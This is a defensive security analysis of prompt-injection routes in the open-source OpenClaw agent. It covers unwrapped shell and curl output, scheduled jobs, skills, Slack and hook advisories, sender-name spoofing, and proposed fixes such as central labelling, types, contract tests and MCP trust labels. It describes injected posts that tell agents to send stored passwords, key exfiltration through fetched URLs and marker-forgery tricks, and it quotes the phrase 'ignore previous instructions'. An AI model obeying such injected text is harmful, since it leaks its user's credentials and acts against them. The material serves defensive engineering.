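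Scanning issue titles would have been worthwhile at Cline, where nothing else checked that channel. But an attacker could keep opening issues, and if the scan missed one malicious title, they could run code. An agent that sorts bug reports has little need for a shell, and taking it away removes that risk however the title is worded.

In the ServiceNow incident, a scanner between the two agents would have examined a request to read one ticket and update another, which is ordinary work for these agents. Comparing the action with the administrator's request would have been more useful, because processing a ticket doesn't require copying another ticket into it. The rule of thumb that David C cites would also have worked, because the agents would have dropped to the user's privileges after reading the description and lost access to the confidential ticket.

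Willison (2025), in a post about Ravia's report, calls EchoLeak another case of the lethal trifecta and a variant of attacks already seen in a dozen products. Under Meta's Rule of Two, Microsoft would have had to remove one of the three properties or involve a person.

Most of the companies' own fixes were limits of this kind. That does not prove that limits work better than scanners, since a company can confirm that links no longer appear more easily than it can confirm that a classifier will catch the next email. The limits also made the products less useful. Engineers can no longer click on links in Gemini's log summaries, including useful ones, and Cline's maintainers again sort bug reports without their agent.

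## An audit of the paths that skipped OpenClaw's content check

The researchers who attacked Copilot, ServiceNow and Gemini could see that an attack worked, but they usually couldn't see which code had checked the content. OpenClaw, the assistant that Zhao and colleagues attacked on a live server, is open source, so anyone can trace each route into the agent's context and see whether it includes the check. In February 2026, a security firm did this and found several routes that skipped the check.

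OpenClaw, formerly Clawdbot and then Moltbot, runs on its user's own computer. A program called the gateway connects a language model to more than a dozen messaging platforms, including WhatsApp, Telegram, Slack, Discord and Signal. The agent can run shell commands, read and write files, fetch web pages and send messages. Text can also reach it in three less obvious ways:

- Skills are text files that teach the agent a task. ClawHub, a public registry, listed 6,461 of them in mid-February 2026.
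- Scheduled jobs wake the agent at set times to do routine work.
- Hooks let other software start or wake the agent, for example when an email arrives in Gmail.

### The wrapping function

OpenClaw's main defence against injected text is a function that encloses outside content in markers. OpenSkyNet's *external-content.ts*, a copy of the code in a project derived from OpenClaw, has a somewhat later version than the one the firm audited. It works like this:

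1. The function looks for forged copies of its own markers in the text and replaces them with a placeholder. To catch disguised copies, it first converts lookalike brackets and letters to ordinary ones and ignores invisible characters.
2. It draws a random identifier of 16 characters.
3. It puts the text between a start marker and an end marker, both carrying the identifier. A few lines at the top name the source and, for an email, the sender and subject.
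4. It puts a security notice in front. The notice tells the model not to treat the text as instructions, and to ignore requests to delete data, run commands, reveal sensitive information or message third parties.

The identifier has about 1.8 × 10¹⁹ possible values, so an outsider can't guess it. The markers are new for every call, as Hines and colleagues advise. The audited version used the same markers every time.

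The notice in step 4 is optional. The code leaves it out for search results, which get only the markers, so a path can count as wrapped and still have the weaker protection.

A separate function checks text for 14 patterns typical of injections, such as "ignore previous instructions". Matches are logged for monitoring, but the text still reaches the model. The venue's false rule about the contact list would match none of the 14 patterns. The audit describes this scan as part of the wrapping, but in OpenSkyNet's copy the wrapping function never calls it. The only caller the audit cites handles sessions started by hooks, so a malicious web page may well not be logged.

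Removing forged markers has been difficult to get right. The real markers have three angle brackets on each side, and Mint Security's audit, *When AI Agents Browse Unprotected*, pointed out that a forgery with two is not removed. A model might still read it as the end of the untrusted block. OpenSkyNet's later code also fails to remove the two-bracket forgery, though the forgery would now lack the right identifier.

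That copy has another bug. It finds a forged marker in a version of the text with invisible characters removed, then replaces the text at the same position in the original. If an attacker puts 40 invisible characters before the forged marker, the function replaces those characters and leaves the marker intact. It also doesn't clean an email's sender and subject lines, which the attacker also writes. OpenClaw's developers have since fixed both bugs in their own code.

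### Mint's audit, path by path

Mint searched OpenClaw version 2026.2.9 for every call to the wrapping functions and checked some findings against version 2026.2.12, dated three days later.

| Path into the agent's context | Wrapped in 2026.2.9? | Later or related changes |
|---|---|---|
| Pages from the web-fetch tool | Yes | |
| Perplexity and Brave search results | Yes | |
| Grok search results | No | Wrapped in 2026.2.12 |
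| Channel metadata, such as a Slack topic | Yes | Could enter the system prompt before 2026.2.3 |
| Sessions started by Gmail or webhooks | Yes | Stricter rules on session names in 2026.2.12 |
| Messages that start scheduled jobs | No | No fix announced in 2026.2.12 |
| Output of shell commands | No | No fix announced in 2026.2.12 |
| Skill files | No | OpenClaw's developers class them as trusted code |

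Mint did the audit by reading the code and doesn't report running any attacks. Other sources support parts of it. An AI-written blog post by Fred (2026), *OpenClaw v2026.2.9*, lists Grok search among that release's new features. If that is right, Grok search was added without the wrapper that the two existing search providers had. The OpenClaw release notes for 2026.2.12 do not mention Grok, so the evidence for the fix is Mint's own reading of the code.

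Mint's table omits a path that appears in the same notes, the output of the browser tool, which lets the agent operate a real web browser. OpenClaw's developers began wrapping that output in version 2026.2.12. An auditor who searches for calls to a function finds only the places that already use it, and still has to work out where else it should be used.

### A test for names beginning with "hook:"

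The code didn't wrap the opening messages of scheduled jobs because it chose what to wrap by the session's name. It treated an opening message as outside content and wrapped it only if the session's name began with "hook:". A scheduled job's name begins with "cron:", so its message went in as trusted text. OpenSkyNet's copy contains the same name check, which confirms this part of Mint's account.

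This gap is probably less serious than it sounds. The opening message of a scheduled job is normally an instruction from the user who set it up, and the agent is supposed to follow it. The test also affects only the opening message. If the job opens a page with the web-fetch tool, that tool wraps the page whatever the session's name. The gap is dangerous if someone else wrote the message, for instance because an injected instruction got the agent to schedule the job.

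The test also had a weakness with hooks. Before version 2026.2.12, software that called a hook could choose the session's name by default. A caller that chose a name without the prefix might have avoided the wrapper, although the release notes don't discuss this. The new version rejects names chosen by the caller unless the user allows them, and the notes recommend allowing only names that begin with "hook:".

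### One page through two tools

Mint's main finding concerns shell commands. The agent can fetch a web page with OpenClaw's own web-fetch tool, or it can run `curl`, a standard program that downloads whatever is at an address. Suppose it opens the venue's page from the earlier example:

- Through the web-fetch tool, the model receives the security notice, a start marker, a line naming the source, the page, and an end marker.
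- Through `curl`, the model receives the page alone, in the same form as the output of any other command.

The same person wrote the same hidden text in both cases. Whether OpenClaw checks it depends on which tool the agent uses, and often a skill's author has made that choice.

Mint's example is Moltbook, a social network where AI agents post and humans can only watch. Its skill file tells an agent to use `curl` for everything, and a scheduled job sends the agent back every 30 minutes:

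1. The job wakes the agent.
2. The agent runs `curl` to download the latest posts.
3. One of the posts contains an instruction to send the agent's stored passwords to an outside address.
4. The post enters the model's context with no marker and no notice.

Anyone with an agent on the network can write such a post. Mint cites research that found hidden injections in about 2.6% of Moltbook posts, without naming the study. The skill's author may have meant no harm, because most programmers would use `curl`. The same applies to a skill that downloads a news feed or a forum thread.

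An attacker could also exploit the gap. A wrapped page might tell the agent that the full booking terms are available through a certain `curl` command. The model would read that text as untrusted and might refuse to run the command, but if it complied, the second page would arrive unmarked. This is a version of the two-stage attack that Greshake and colleagues suggested.

Mint recommends wrapping the output of commands that make network requests. This would cover the Moltbook skill, but the source of a command's output is not always clear from the command's text. The agent can save a page to a file with one command and print the file with another. Only the first command makes a network request, so the printed page would not be wrapped.

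Nobody seems to have measured how much the missing markers matter. Plain delimiters gave only limited protection in earlier tests, and an attack that succeeds despite the markers would work through either tool. A useful test would send the same pages to OpenClaw through both tools and compare how often the agent follows malicious instructions in them.

Mint lists skill files as unwrapped, but a skill consists of instructions that the agent is meant to follow, so telling the model to ignore them would make skills useless. The risk depends on who can change those instructions. Moltbook's instructions have the agent periodically download a new file of routine tasks from the website, so the site's operators, or anyone who breaks into the site, can keep giving the agent orders.

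### Approval for commands

If an unmarked post persuades the model to run a command, a check on the command could still stop it. OpenClaw's check, called exec approvals, can refuse commands, permit only those on a list, or ask the user. The nominal default in version 2026.2.9 was to refuse.

Mint found that this default had no effect. OpenClaw could run commands in a sandbox or directly on the computer. The sandbox code skipped the approval check, presumably because isolation made it unnecessary. By default, OpenClaw sent commands through the sandbox code, but the sandbox itself was switched off, so the commands ran directly on the computer without isolation or approval.

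OpenClaw's *Security Policy* states that commands run on the host computer when no sandbox is active, and calls this expected for an assistant with one trusted user. OpenClaw tells users in its security programme that the agent needs approval for dangerous commands by default, but its later documentation describes running commands without prompts as the intended default, "not a vulnerability by itself".

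Turning on approvals would not block every route. Mint describes an injection that asks the agent to read its own settings file, which contains access keys, and then to open a web address with the file's contents in it. The agent does this with its file-reading and web-fetch tools, which the approval system doesn't cover. OpenClaw would wrap the page that came back, but the request would already have sent out the keys.

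### Outside text in trusted places

Missing markers leave the model to judge a text for itself. OpenClaw has also had bugs that presented outside text to the model as trusted. Its developers have published advisories, which are formal notices of a security flaw, on several of them:

| Outside content | Where it ended up | Affected versions | Fixed in | Severity (0 to 10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slack channel topics and descriptions | The system prompt | Up to 2026.2.2 | 2026.2.3 | 3.7, low |
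| Slack thread messages from senders not on the allowlist | The agent's context | Up to 2026.4.1 | 2026.4.2 | 2.3, low |
| Messages from wake hooks | Trusted "System:" messages | Before 2026.4.8 | 2026.4.8 | 7.8, high |

OpenClaw could copy a Slack channel's topic, the line of text at the top of the channel, into the system prompt. According to GitHub's *GHSA-782P-5FR5-7FJ8* (2026), also known as CVE-2026-24764, this affected only users who had connected Slack. If the agent had tools, a successful injection could make it use them or reveal data. The advisory's title calls this "Remote Code Execution", but OSV's *CVE-2026-24764* (2026) scores it at 3.7. That score assumes a difficult attack with limited damage, which is hard to reconcile with the title. Mint found that version 2026.2.9 wrapped channel metadata, which is consistent with the fix having come in a version numbered six days earlier.

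**Slack threads.** An OpenClaw user can keep an allowlist of people who may give the agent orders in Slack. As GitHub's *GHSA-QM77-8QJP-4VCM* (2026) explains, the list did not cover the rest of a thread:

1. Someone who is not on the list posts a message in a thread. OpenClaw ignores it.
2. Someone on the list replies in the same thread.
3. OpenClaw checks the person who replied, accepts the message, and fetches the earlier part of the thread as background.
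4. The first person's message enters the agent's context.

This is a small perimeter defence. The fix filters the thread by the same allowlist. OSV's *CVE-2026-41358* (2026) scores the flaw at 2.3 on the newest version of the severity scale. GitLab's *GHSA-7hrg-5w46-5r2x* (2026), a withdrawn duplicate, scores it at 5.4, or medium, on the previous version. Rapid7's *CVE-2026-41376* describes a similar flaw in OpenClaw's connector for the chat platform Matrix.

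A **wake hook** lets other software wake the agent with a message. GitLab's *GHSA-jf56-mccx-5f3f* (2026) reports that OpenClaw could put this message into the trusted "System:" channel when it should have delivered it as an untrusted event. A line beginning with "System:" is one of the 14 patterns that OpenClaw's own scanner treats as a sign of attack.

OpenClaw authenticated the sender, but this doesn't make the content safe, because an authenticated mail program can forward a stranger's email through the hook. Signed messages between agents have the same limitation.

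Version 2026.4.8 also fixed a flaw that bears on Mint's main finding. According to GitLab's *GHSA-gfmx-pph7-g46x* (2026), OpenClaw could pass output from background processes to the model as trusted "System:" events. A step in the code lowered the trust level of such output, but it skipped the output of local commands that finished in the background. So it seems that a page downloaded in the background could have reached the model without a warning and with more authority than an ordinary tool result.

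The severity scores are a poor guide to which of these flaws matters most. Two flaws promoted untrusted text in similar ways, one into the system prompt and one into a "System:" message, yet one scored 3.7 and the other 7.8. Much of the gap comes from assumptions about the attack's difficulty and damage, both of which depend on the model and the tools the user has enabled. None of the advisories reports an attack on a real user.

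### What OpenClaw's developers count as a vulnerability

None of these advisories covers unwrapped shell output, and the project probably wouldn't issue one under its rules. The *Security Policy* puts prompt injection out of scope unless the attack also gets past a login, a tool policy, a sandbox or command approval. It states that the model is "not a trusted principal" and that anyone assessing a deployment should assume injected text can manipulate the model. On this view, markers make attacks less likely but are not a security boundary, so a path that lacks them does not violate a security boundary.

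This position is reasonable, and much the same as NVIDIA's case for controls outside the model, but OpenClaw leaves two of those controls, the sandbox and command approvals, off by default. If a user hasn't switched on either one, little besides the model's own judgement prevents a hostile Moltbook post from leading to a shell command. Content fetched with `curl` also reaches the model without the warning.

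OpenClaw's *Security* describes the defaults as conservative. On an ordinary installation, most chat channels answer an unknown sender with a pairing code instead of processing the message, and groups need the user's approval. These defaults limit who can write to the agent directly, but OpenClaw's *Prompt injection* acknowledges that they don't affect what the agent reads.

The policy also treats the agent's memory files as trusted, on the grounds that anyone who can edit them already controls the computer. But the agent can write files in its workspace, so an injected instruction might make it save a false note to memory without any outsider editing the files directly. If a memory search later returned the note, that would count as expected behaviour under the policy.

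### The paths in later versions

The documentation suggests that OpenClaw's developers have extended the wrapper considerably since February. *Prompt injection* describes wrapping text extracted from attached documents, files that other programs submit to the gateway, and content from fetch tools, read tools and messaging channels. The wrapper now also strips the special tokens that many self-hosted models use to mark who is speaking. Otherwise, if a web page contained the token that opens a system message, some software would pass it to the model as a real one.

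OpenClaw now refuses to run a command if the user explicitly asks for the sandbox and none is running. If the user has not chosen where to run the command, it runs on the host.

OpenClaw's handling of Slack threads is less clear. A newer setting controls whether the agent sees quoted messages and thread history from people who are not on the allowlist, and by default the agent sees all of it. The documentation classifies complaints about this default as suggestions for improvement. It doesn't explain how the default works with the filter added in 2026.4.2, so a user who relies on the allowlist should set the stricter option and test it.

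OpenClaw recommends giving untrusted content to a separate reader agent without dangerous tools, which passes a summary to the main agent. The office assistant's research sub-agent worked this way, and its summary still contained the false rule about the contact list.

*Prompt injection* does not list shell output among the content that gets wrapped. ClawKit's *safe-exec*, a skill listed in an unofficial directory, is meant to put random markers around the output of commands such as `curl`. It can help only if the user installs it and the agent uses it, and the Moltbook skill's instructions still have the agent run plain `curl`.

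## Why new integrations miss the check and how adoption is made uniform

In February 2026, OpenClaw's developers added Grok search without using their existing function for wrapping outside text. This was an easy mistake to make because a new search tool works just as well without the check. OpenClaw's published security flaws show that the people who write its integrations have repeated several mistakes of this kind, and these suggest ways to prevent them.

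### Fifteen adapters and one repeated mistake

*A Security Analysis of the OpenClaw AI Agent Framework* (Suwansathit, Zhang and Gu, 2026) sorts 470 advisories that researchers filed between 31 January and 15 April 2026 by the part of OpenClaw where each flaw occurred. The channel interface, which receives messages from platforms such as Telegram and Slack, accounts for 119, or about a quarter. Only the gateway has more, with 121. The counts partly reflect where researchers chose to look.

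The channel interface has 15 adapters, each written separately for its own platform. For these, Suwansathit and colleagues rely on an earlier snapshot of 190 advisories, of which 35 concern channels. In 13 of the 35, the adapter trusted a sender name that the sender could change. The adapter for Nextcloud Talk, a chat program, had this flaw:

1. The owner puts "alice" on the list of people who may give the agent orders, meaning the account with the permanent ID "alice".
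2. Another user changes their display name to "alice", which requires no special permission.
3. The adapter doesn't find this user's ID on the list, so it tries the display name and finds a match.
4. OpenClaw accepts the message.

OpenClaw's Telegram adapter accepted usernames as identification for trusted contacts. If a contact gave up a username, whoever claimed it next could give the agent orders. The adapter's tests had confirmed that matching by username worked. The developers fixed the flaw and reversed the test, which now passes only if the adapter rejects messages from senders who match only by username.

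These 13 flaws concern who may address the agent, not what a message says, so they aren't cases of text that missed the wrapper. But they are related to that problem in two ways. First, a stranger who passes the sender check can speak to the model with a user's authority, and all five models that Zhao and colleagues tested followed strangers' instructions when the messages carried the user's label. Second, the developers of about a dozen adapters all made the same wrong security decision, which didn't affect whether their adapters worked, and whether to wrap a piece of text is a decision of the same kind.

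Some of the flaws do concern content. Four advisories describe text that OpenClaw put into the model's context without accounting for instructions it might contain. The sources were the Slack topics described earlier, log headers from the error-tracking service Sentry, names of linked resources, and file paths.

Suwansathit and colleagues blame OpenClaw's practice of enforcing trust separately at each call site (each place where the code uses a function), without a single policy. They argue that one shared function for identifying senders would have prevented all 13 flaws. This is likely only if the shared function had the right rule. The Nextcloud code listed a display-name match as a valid result, so its developers had chosen to allow it, and a shared function could have allowed it on every platform. An auditor would at least have had only one function to examine.

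The paper also attributes the 119 channel advisories to "a single recurring root cause", changeable sender names. Its own breakdown doesn't support this, since 22 of the 35 early advisories have other causes and the paper doesn't classify the 84 later ones.

Per-boundary defence has a serious weakness when developers must call the checks by hand, because each new integration is another chance to forget. If 15 developers each add one integration, and each independently remembers the check 95% of the time, the chance that all 15 remember is 0.95¹⁵, or 46%. This is a reason to have software apply the checks automatically, but it doesn't make a single check at the edge any safer.

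### A guard that some code avoided, and a missing field

A shared check doesn't help if an adapter can bypass it. OpenClaw had a shared guard against server-side request forgery, in which an attacker makes a program fetch an address the attacker can't reach directly, such as a server on a company's internal network. According to OSV's *OpenClaw* (2026) entry for advisory GHSA-7qf6-h84j-8fq4, the Microsoft Teams adapter sometimes used its own code to download messages and attachments, and some of these downloads bypassed the guard.

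The advisory warns of "policy drift", in which separate versions of a rule gradually diverge. In version 2026.2.26, OpenClaw's developers routed the downloads through the shared guard and moved the rules for approved hostnames into a library that all adapters can use. The flaw scored only 2.3 out of 10 for severity.

The adapter for Mattermost, a workplace chat platform, could process an event without applying the policy for direct messages if the event lacked the field that normally states its channel type. OSV's *OpenClaw* (2026), in its entry for GHSA-gp79-m99v-gjmh, rates this flaw 6.3 (medium) and lists 2026.5.6 as the first fixed version. Neither advisory reports an attack on a real user.

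### One function that builds the context

The harness can apply the check itself at the choke point where it assembles the model's context. A function there can reject any text that arrives without a known source:

```
function add_to_context(text, source):
    if source is not in KNOWN_SOURCES:
        raise error "text without a known source"
    if source is in TRUSTED_SOURCES:
        context.append(text)
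    else:
        context.append(wrap(text, source))
```

With this function in place, whoever added Grok search would have seen an error the first time they tried it. Once they labelled the results as web search, the function would have wrapped them. Shell output would have needed a label too, so a missing one would not have gone unnoticed.

Suwansathit and colleagues propose such a label for every string that enters the context, including skill files, tool outputs and channel metadata. They also want an instruction's origin to affect whether the system allows a tool call. They modeled their proposal on a fix that OpenClaw's developers made for messages between agents.

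One OpenClaw agent can send a prompt to another agent's session. Because model providers expect user and assistant messages to alternate, OpenClaw stored these prompts as user messages, with nothing to show that an agent had sent them. An attacker who had taken over one agent could therefore give orders to another in the user's name. The fix records whether a message came from an outside user, another session or the system itself. When OpenClaw rebuilds a conversation, it puts a short note before each message from another session. It also leaves these messages out when it builds the agent's long-term memory.

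The note alone may not help much, since naming the sender did little by itself in Lee and Tiwari's tests. The record is more useful to ordinary code, such as the code that writes to memory, because code can apply a fixed rule.

Suwansathit and colleagues say outsiders can't forge the record because OpenClaw rejects any value that isn't one of the three. That check alone isn't enough, because an outsider who could set the field would simply choose a permitted value. The harness has to set the label. It could give each integration its own version of the function with the source already filled in:

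```
telegram.add = function(text):
    add_to_context(text, source = "telegram")
```

This also prevents a hurried developer from getting rid of the error by labelling untrusted text "system". The method still depends on integrations having no other way to write to the context.

### A separate type for untrusted text

`add_to_context` detects a missing label only when the program runs, so a mistake in rarely used code could go unnoticed for months. A compiler can catch the mistake earlier if untrusted text has its own type. OpenClaw is written largely in TypeScript, a version of JavaScript whose compiler checks that each function receives the right type of value. The rules could be:

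```
fetch_page(url)       returns UntrustedText
wrap(UntrustedText)   returns PromptText
build_prompt(...)     accepts only PromptText

build_prompt(fetch_page(url))          # does not compile
build_prompt(wrap(fetch_page(url)))    # compiles
```

`build_prompt` should also reject ordinary strings. Someone who connects a new service without knowing about `UntrustedText` will then get an error that directs them to the wrapper.

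The Nextcloud fix did something similar on a small scale. The function that checked the allowlist used to report whether a match was by wildcard, ID or name. The developers removed "name" from the possible results, so leftover code that tries to handle a match by name no longer compiles.

Types help developers who want to follow the rules, but the harness still needs its check at run time because types are easy to bypass. TypeScript removes them when it compiles to JavaScript, and a developer can tell the compiler to treat any value as `PromptText`. Someone who writes a plugin in plain JavaScript gets no warning.

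### Refusing by default

The Mattermost advisory doesn't include the faulty code, but a check with this flaw could look like this:

```
if event.channel_type == "direct" and sender is not allowed:
    refuse
accept
```

If the channel type is missing, the condition is false and the code accepts the event. A safer version accepts an event only after a policy has approved it:

```
if event.channel_type == "direct":  return direct_policy(event)
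if event.channel_type == "group":   return group_policy(event)
refuse
```

OpenClaw's rules for shell commands had the same weakness. OpenClaw blocked the `sort` option `--compress-program` because it makes `sort` run another program. But the common GNU version of `sort` also accepts shortened option names, and OpenClaw let `--compress-prog` through because its blocklist contained only the full name. The fixed code works out which option a shortened name stands for and refuses names that are unknown or ambiguous.

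The drawback is that harmless changes can stop an integration from working. If Mattermost renamed the field, the safer version would refuse every message, though users would at least notice at once. For outside content, the harness can wrap any text whose source it doesn't recognise instead of refusing it. The agent can still read the text, but the developer gets no error showing that a label is missing.

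### A shared interface and tests for every adapter

OpenClaw's developers have since begun to take the decision about senders away from adapters. OpenClaw's *Channel ingress API* describes an experimental interface in which the adapter reports facts about a message, such as the sender's ID and the type of conversation, and OpenClaw's core code applies the policy. The interface grades each identifier by how strongly it is tied to the sender:

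| Grade | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Verified | A trusted connection tied this exact identifier to this sender | Discord user ID |
| Asserted | A trusted party vouched for the sender, but not for this exact identifier | Microsoft Teams sender ID |
| Unverified | The identifier is stable, but nobody has proved who owns it | Any field missing from an adapter's list of grades for a message |
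| Mutable | The identifier can change, or several people can share it | Display name |

The core compares the grade with a minimum, which is "asserted" by default, so a display name isn't enough unless a setting allows matching by name. The documentation states that "Unsupported never means allowed", and the interface also refuses by default in several cases, such as when it can't look up who belongs to a group.

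An adapter's author no longer has to decide whether a display name is good enough, but must grade it correctly. An adapter that reported display names as verified would bring back the old flaw.

Adapters also still do much of the work themselves. OpenClaw's *Building channel plugins* makes each plugin responsible for handling its own incoming messages and verifying the signatures on requests from the platform. The guide's sample code parses a request and passes it on, with a comment about verifying signatures but no separate step to do so. A developer who copied the code without adding that step could release an adapter that accepts forged messages.

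Contract tests can catch such omissions. They run the same checks on every registered adapter, so a new adapter gets them without its author having to write any:

```
for channel in all_registered_channels():
    allow only the account with ID "alice"

    channel.receive(id = "mallory", name = "alice", text = "hello")
    assert the agent received nothing

    token = random_token()
    channel.receive(id = "alice", text = "see below",
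                    quoted_from_stranger = token)
    assert token appears only inside the untrusted markers
```

The first assertion would have failed on the old Nextcloud adapter. The second tests the content check. According to OpenClaw's *Contract tests*, the project automatically runs tests of this kind on all registered plugins and channels. The listed categories include default group policy, threading and the format of outgoing messages. None covers wrapping outside text, so an adapter could apparently pass every test and still send that text to the model unwrapped.

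Suwansathit and colleagues believe that shared tests would have exposed three flaws in how the Telnyx, Telegram and Twilio adapters verified incoming requests. This seems right for Telnyx, where verification was missing. But Twilio's flaw was a deliberate option, documented as "less secure", and a shared test would have caught it only if its author had considered the option unacceptable. Telegram's old username test had the same weakness, because it enforced what its author wrongly believed was correct.

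### Static rules in code review

Reviewers can also search source code for places where a check seems to be missing. In *Local LLM Agents as Vulnerable Runtimes*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) built ClawAudit, a set of rules for Semgrep and CodeQL, two existing static analysers that examine code without running it.

One rule looks for folder names that go into the system prompt without cleaning. OSV's *OpenClaw* (2026) describes a flaw of this kind, GHSA-2qj5-gwg2-xwc4, and scores it at 8.6, or high. OpenClaw put the name of its working folder into the system prompt, so an attacker could exploit it by getting OpenClaw to run in a folder whose name contained special characters. In simplified form, the rule is:

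```
find:    a text template that includes a variable
         with a name like workspaceDir or cwd
unless:  the surrounding code calls
         sanitizePromptText or stripControlChars
report:  "folder name enters the prompt without cleaning"
```

Zhang and colleagues collected 446 OpenClaw advisories for which they could recover the vulnerable code. They wrote their rules using the 229 advisories published before 1 April 2026 and then tested them once on the 217 published later. Recall is the share of those 217 flaws that a tool found:

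| Tool | Standard rules | With ClawAudit's rules added |
|---|---|---|
| Semgrep | 21.7% (47 of 217) | 66.8% (145 of 217) |
| CodeQL | 13.8% (30 of 217) | 75.1% (163 of 217) |

Recall on the earlier advisories was similar, at 65.5% and 79.0% with the new rules, so the rules were not just fitted to the flaws their authors had studied. However, the definition of "found" is generous, because a tool gets credit for reporting anything in any file that the developers changed to fix the flaw, even on an unrelated line. Running the same rules on the repaired files would help measure how often that credit is undeserved, since a rule that still gave the same warning after the repair probably hadn't detected the flaw.

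Only three of the 47 Semgrep rules and four of the 30 CodeQL queries deal with outside text in the context, by checking how the agent builds prompts and writes to memory. Most of the others target familiar software flaws, such as file paths that lead outside the permitted folder. Zhang and colleagues don't report recall separately for prompt handling, so the high overall figures may not apply to missing wrappers.

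When Zhang and colleagues ran the rules on OpenClaw's full source code, Semgrep produced 3,473 findings and CodeQL 3,756. One reviewer examined 25 from each and judged that three in each set matched the pattern the rule was meant to find, a precision of only 12%. At that rate, about 3,050 of the Semgrep findings would be false alarms. The rate is uncertain because the sample had only 50 findings, and a match isn't necessarily a flaw that an attacker could exploit.

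All six correct findings came from narrow rules, while the rules that fired most often produced none in the sample. A project could therefore start with the narrow rules and run them only on newly changed code, where false alarms take little time to dismiss. Zhang and colleagues didn't test the rules this way.

A rule for missing wrappers would be harder to write, because the text may pass through several functions between the network and the prompt. CodeQL can follow data through a program, but 21 of its 104 standard queries, including those for command injection and request forgery, failed to finish on OpenClaw's code within four hours each. Searching for a particular variable name is much faster but misses integrations that use a different name.

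Rules are also poor at catching incomplete lists of forbidden items. Even with ClawAudit, the tools found only 37.5% and 50% of these flaws, because the faulty code looks the same as correct code. Integrations written outside the project may escape review altogether. OpenClaw's plugin testing guide says the project's automated style and import rules don't apply to external plugins, though it recommends following them.

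### What a shared check costs

A central function can't determine from the text alone whether a command's output is today's date or a page downloaded with `curl`. The harness could label all shell output as untrusted. This is safe, but if the developers limit what an agent may do after reading untrusted text, it would restrict an agent that has only checked the date. The harness could instead rely on the label from the command tool, but then correct labeling depends on the integration again.

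OpenClaw's identifier grades have a similar problem. When Slack delivers a message directly, it ties the user's ID to the sender. If the message comes through a relay, OpenClaw can authenticate the relay but has no end-to-end proof of the sender. Both routes share one declaration, so OpenClaw gives Slack IDs the weaker grade, "asserted", even when they arrive directly. The documentation suggests splitting the declaration or supplying a weaker grade for individual messages when a route can't support the shared grade.

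A bug in shared code affects every channel that uses it. Suwansathit and colleagues count seven advisories about ways to bypass the request-forgery guard. For example, an attacker could get some internal addresses past it by writing them in a different notation. Routing the Teams downloads through the guard therefore exposed them to any flaws that remained in it. But one repair to the guard protects every adapter, whereas the sender-name error had to be repaired in each adapter separately.

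Stricter shared rules can also break existing installations. When the Telegram adapter stopped accepting usernames, people whose allowlists contained only usernames would have lost access. OpenClaw's developers wrote a repair tool that looks up each username and replaces it with the account's permanent numeric ID. A change to a rule shared by 15 adapters could require a separate repair like this for each one.

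### Trust labels in MCP and A2A

The harness would have less to guess if a tool sent a label along with its results. The MCP tool protocol already has four labels, but they describe the tool and not the content it returns. According to Stacklok's *Tool annotations are becoming the risk vocabulary for agentic systems* (2026), a post by a software company, they indicate whether a tool:

- only reads data;
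- can destroy data;
- has no further effect if the agent repeats a call;
- deals with outside parties.

A tool without labels is treated as the worst case by default, meaning potentially destructive and in contact with outsiders. But labeling a search tool as one that reaches the open web doesn't show which parts of its results outsiders wrote.

A proposal called SEP-1913 would label the content. Model Context Protocol (2026) lists it among five open proposals for new labels or related features, and reports that GitHub and OpenAI wrote it together after finding gaps while using MCP in their own products. In July 2026, the MCP interest group on tool annotations still listed it as a draft.

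A summary in the discussion of Model Context Protocol's *SEP-1862*, a related proposal, describes how a server could mark a result as sensitive, private, from an open source or possibly malicious, and record where it came from. Each item in a list of search results could have its own labels. The proposal also includes rules for passing the labels on, so that sensitivity marks persist from one agent session to another.

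In the office assistant, marks on the venue's page and the contact list could supply the labels that the rules on outgoing email need.

But the labels would come from the server, and a malicious server could omit or falsify them. The receiving harness should therefore treat anything without a label as untrusted, and accept a label that relaxes its checks only from a server it already trusts.

The proposal would need conformance tests before it could become final on the Model Context Protocol (MCP) standards track. MCP's index of proposals lists this requirement as an adopted rule, SEP-2484. Such tests could show that a server or client handles the labels in the required format, but not that a server labels its content truthfully.

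Agents from different developers can also exchange messages through A2A, a separate protocol. The MCP proposal doesn't specify whether A2A messages carry an equivalent label. If the research sub-agent received a labelled page through MCP and sent its summary to the orchestrator through A2A, the label would protect the orchestrator only if the sub-agent's harness copied it into the message and the orchestrator's harness enforced it.
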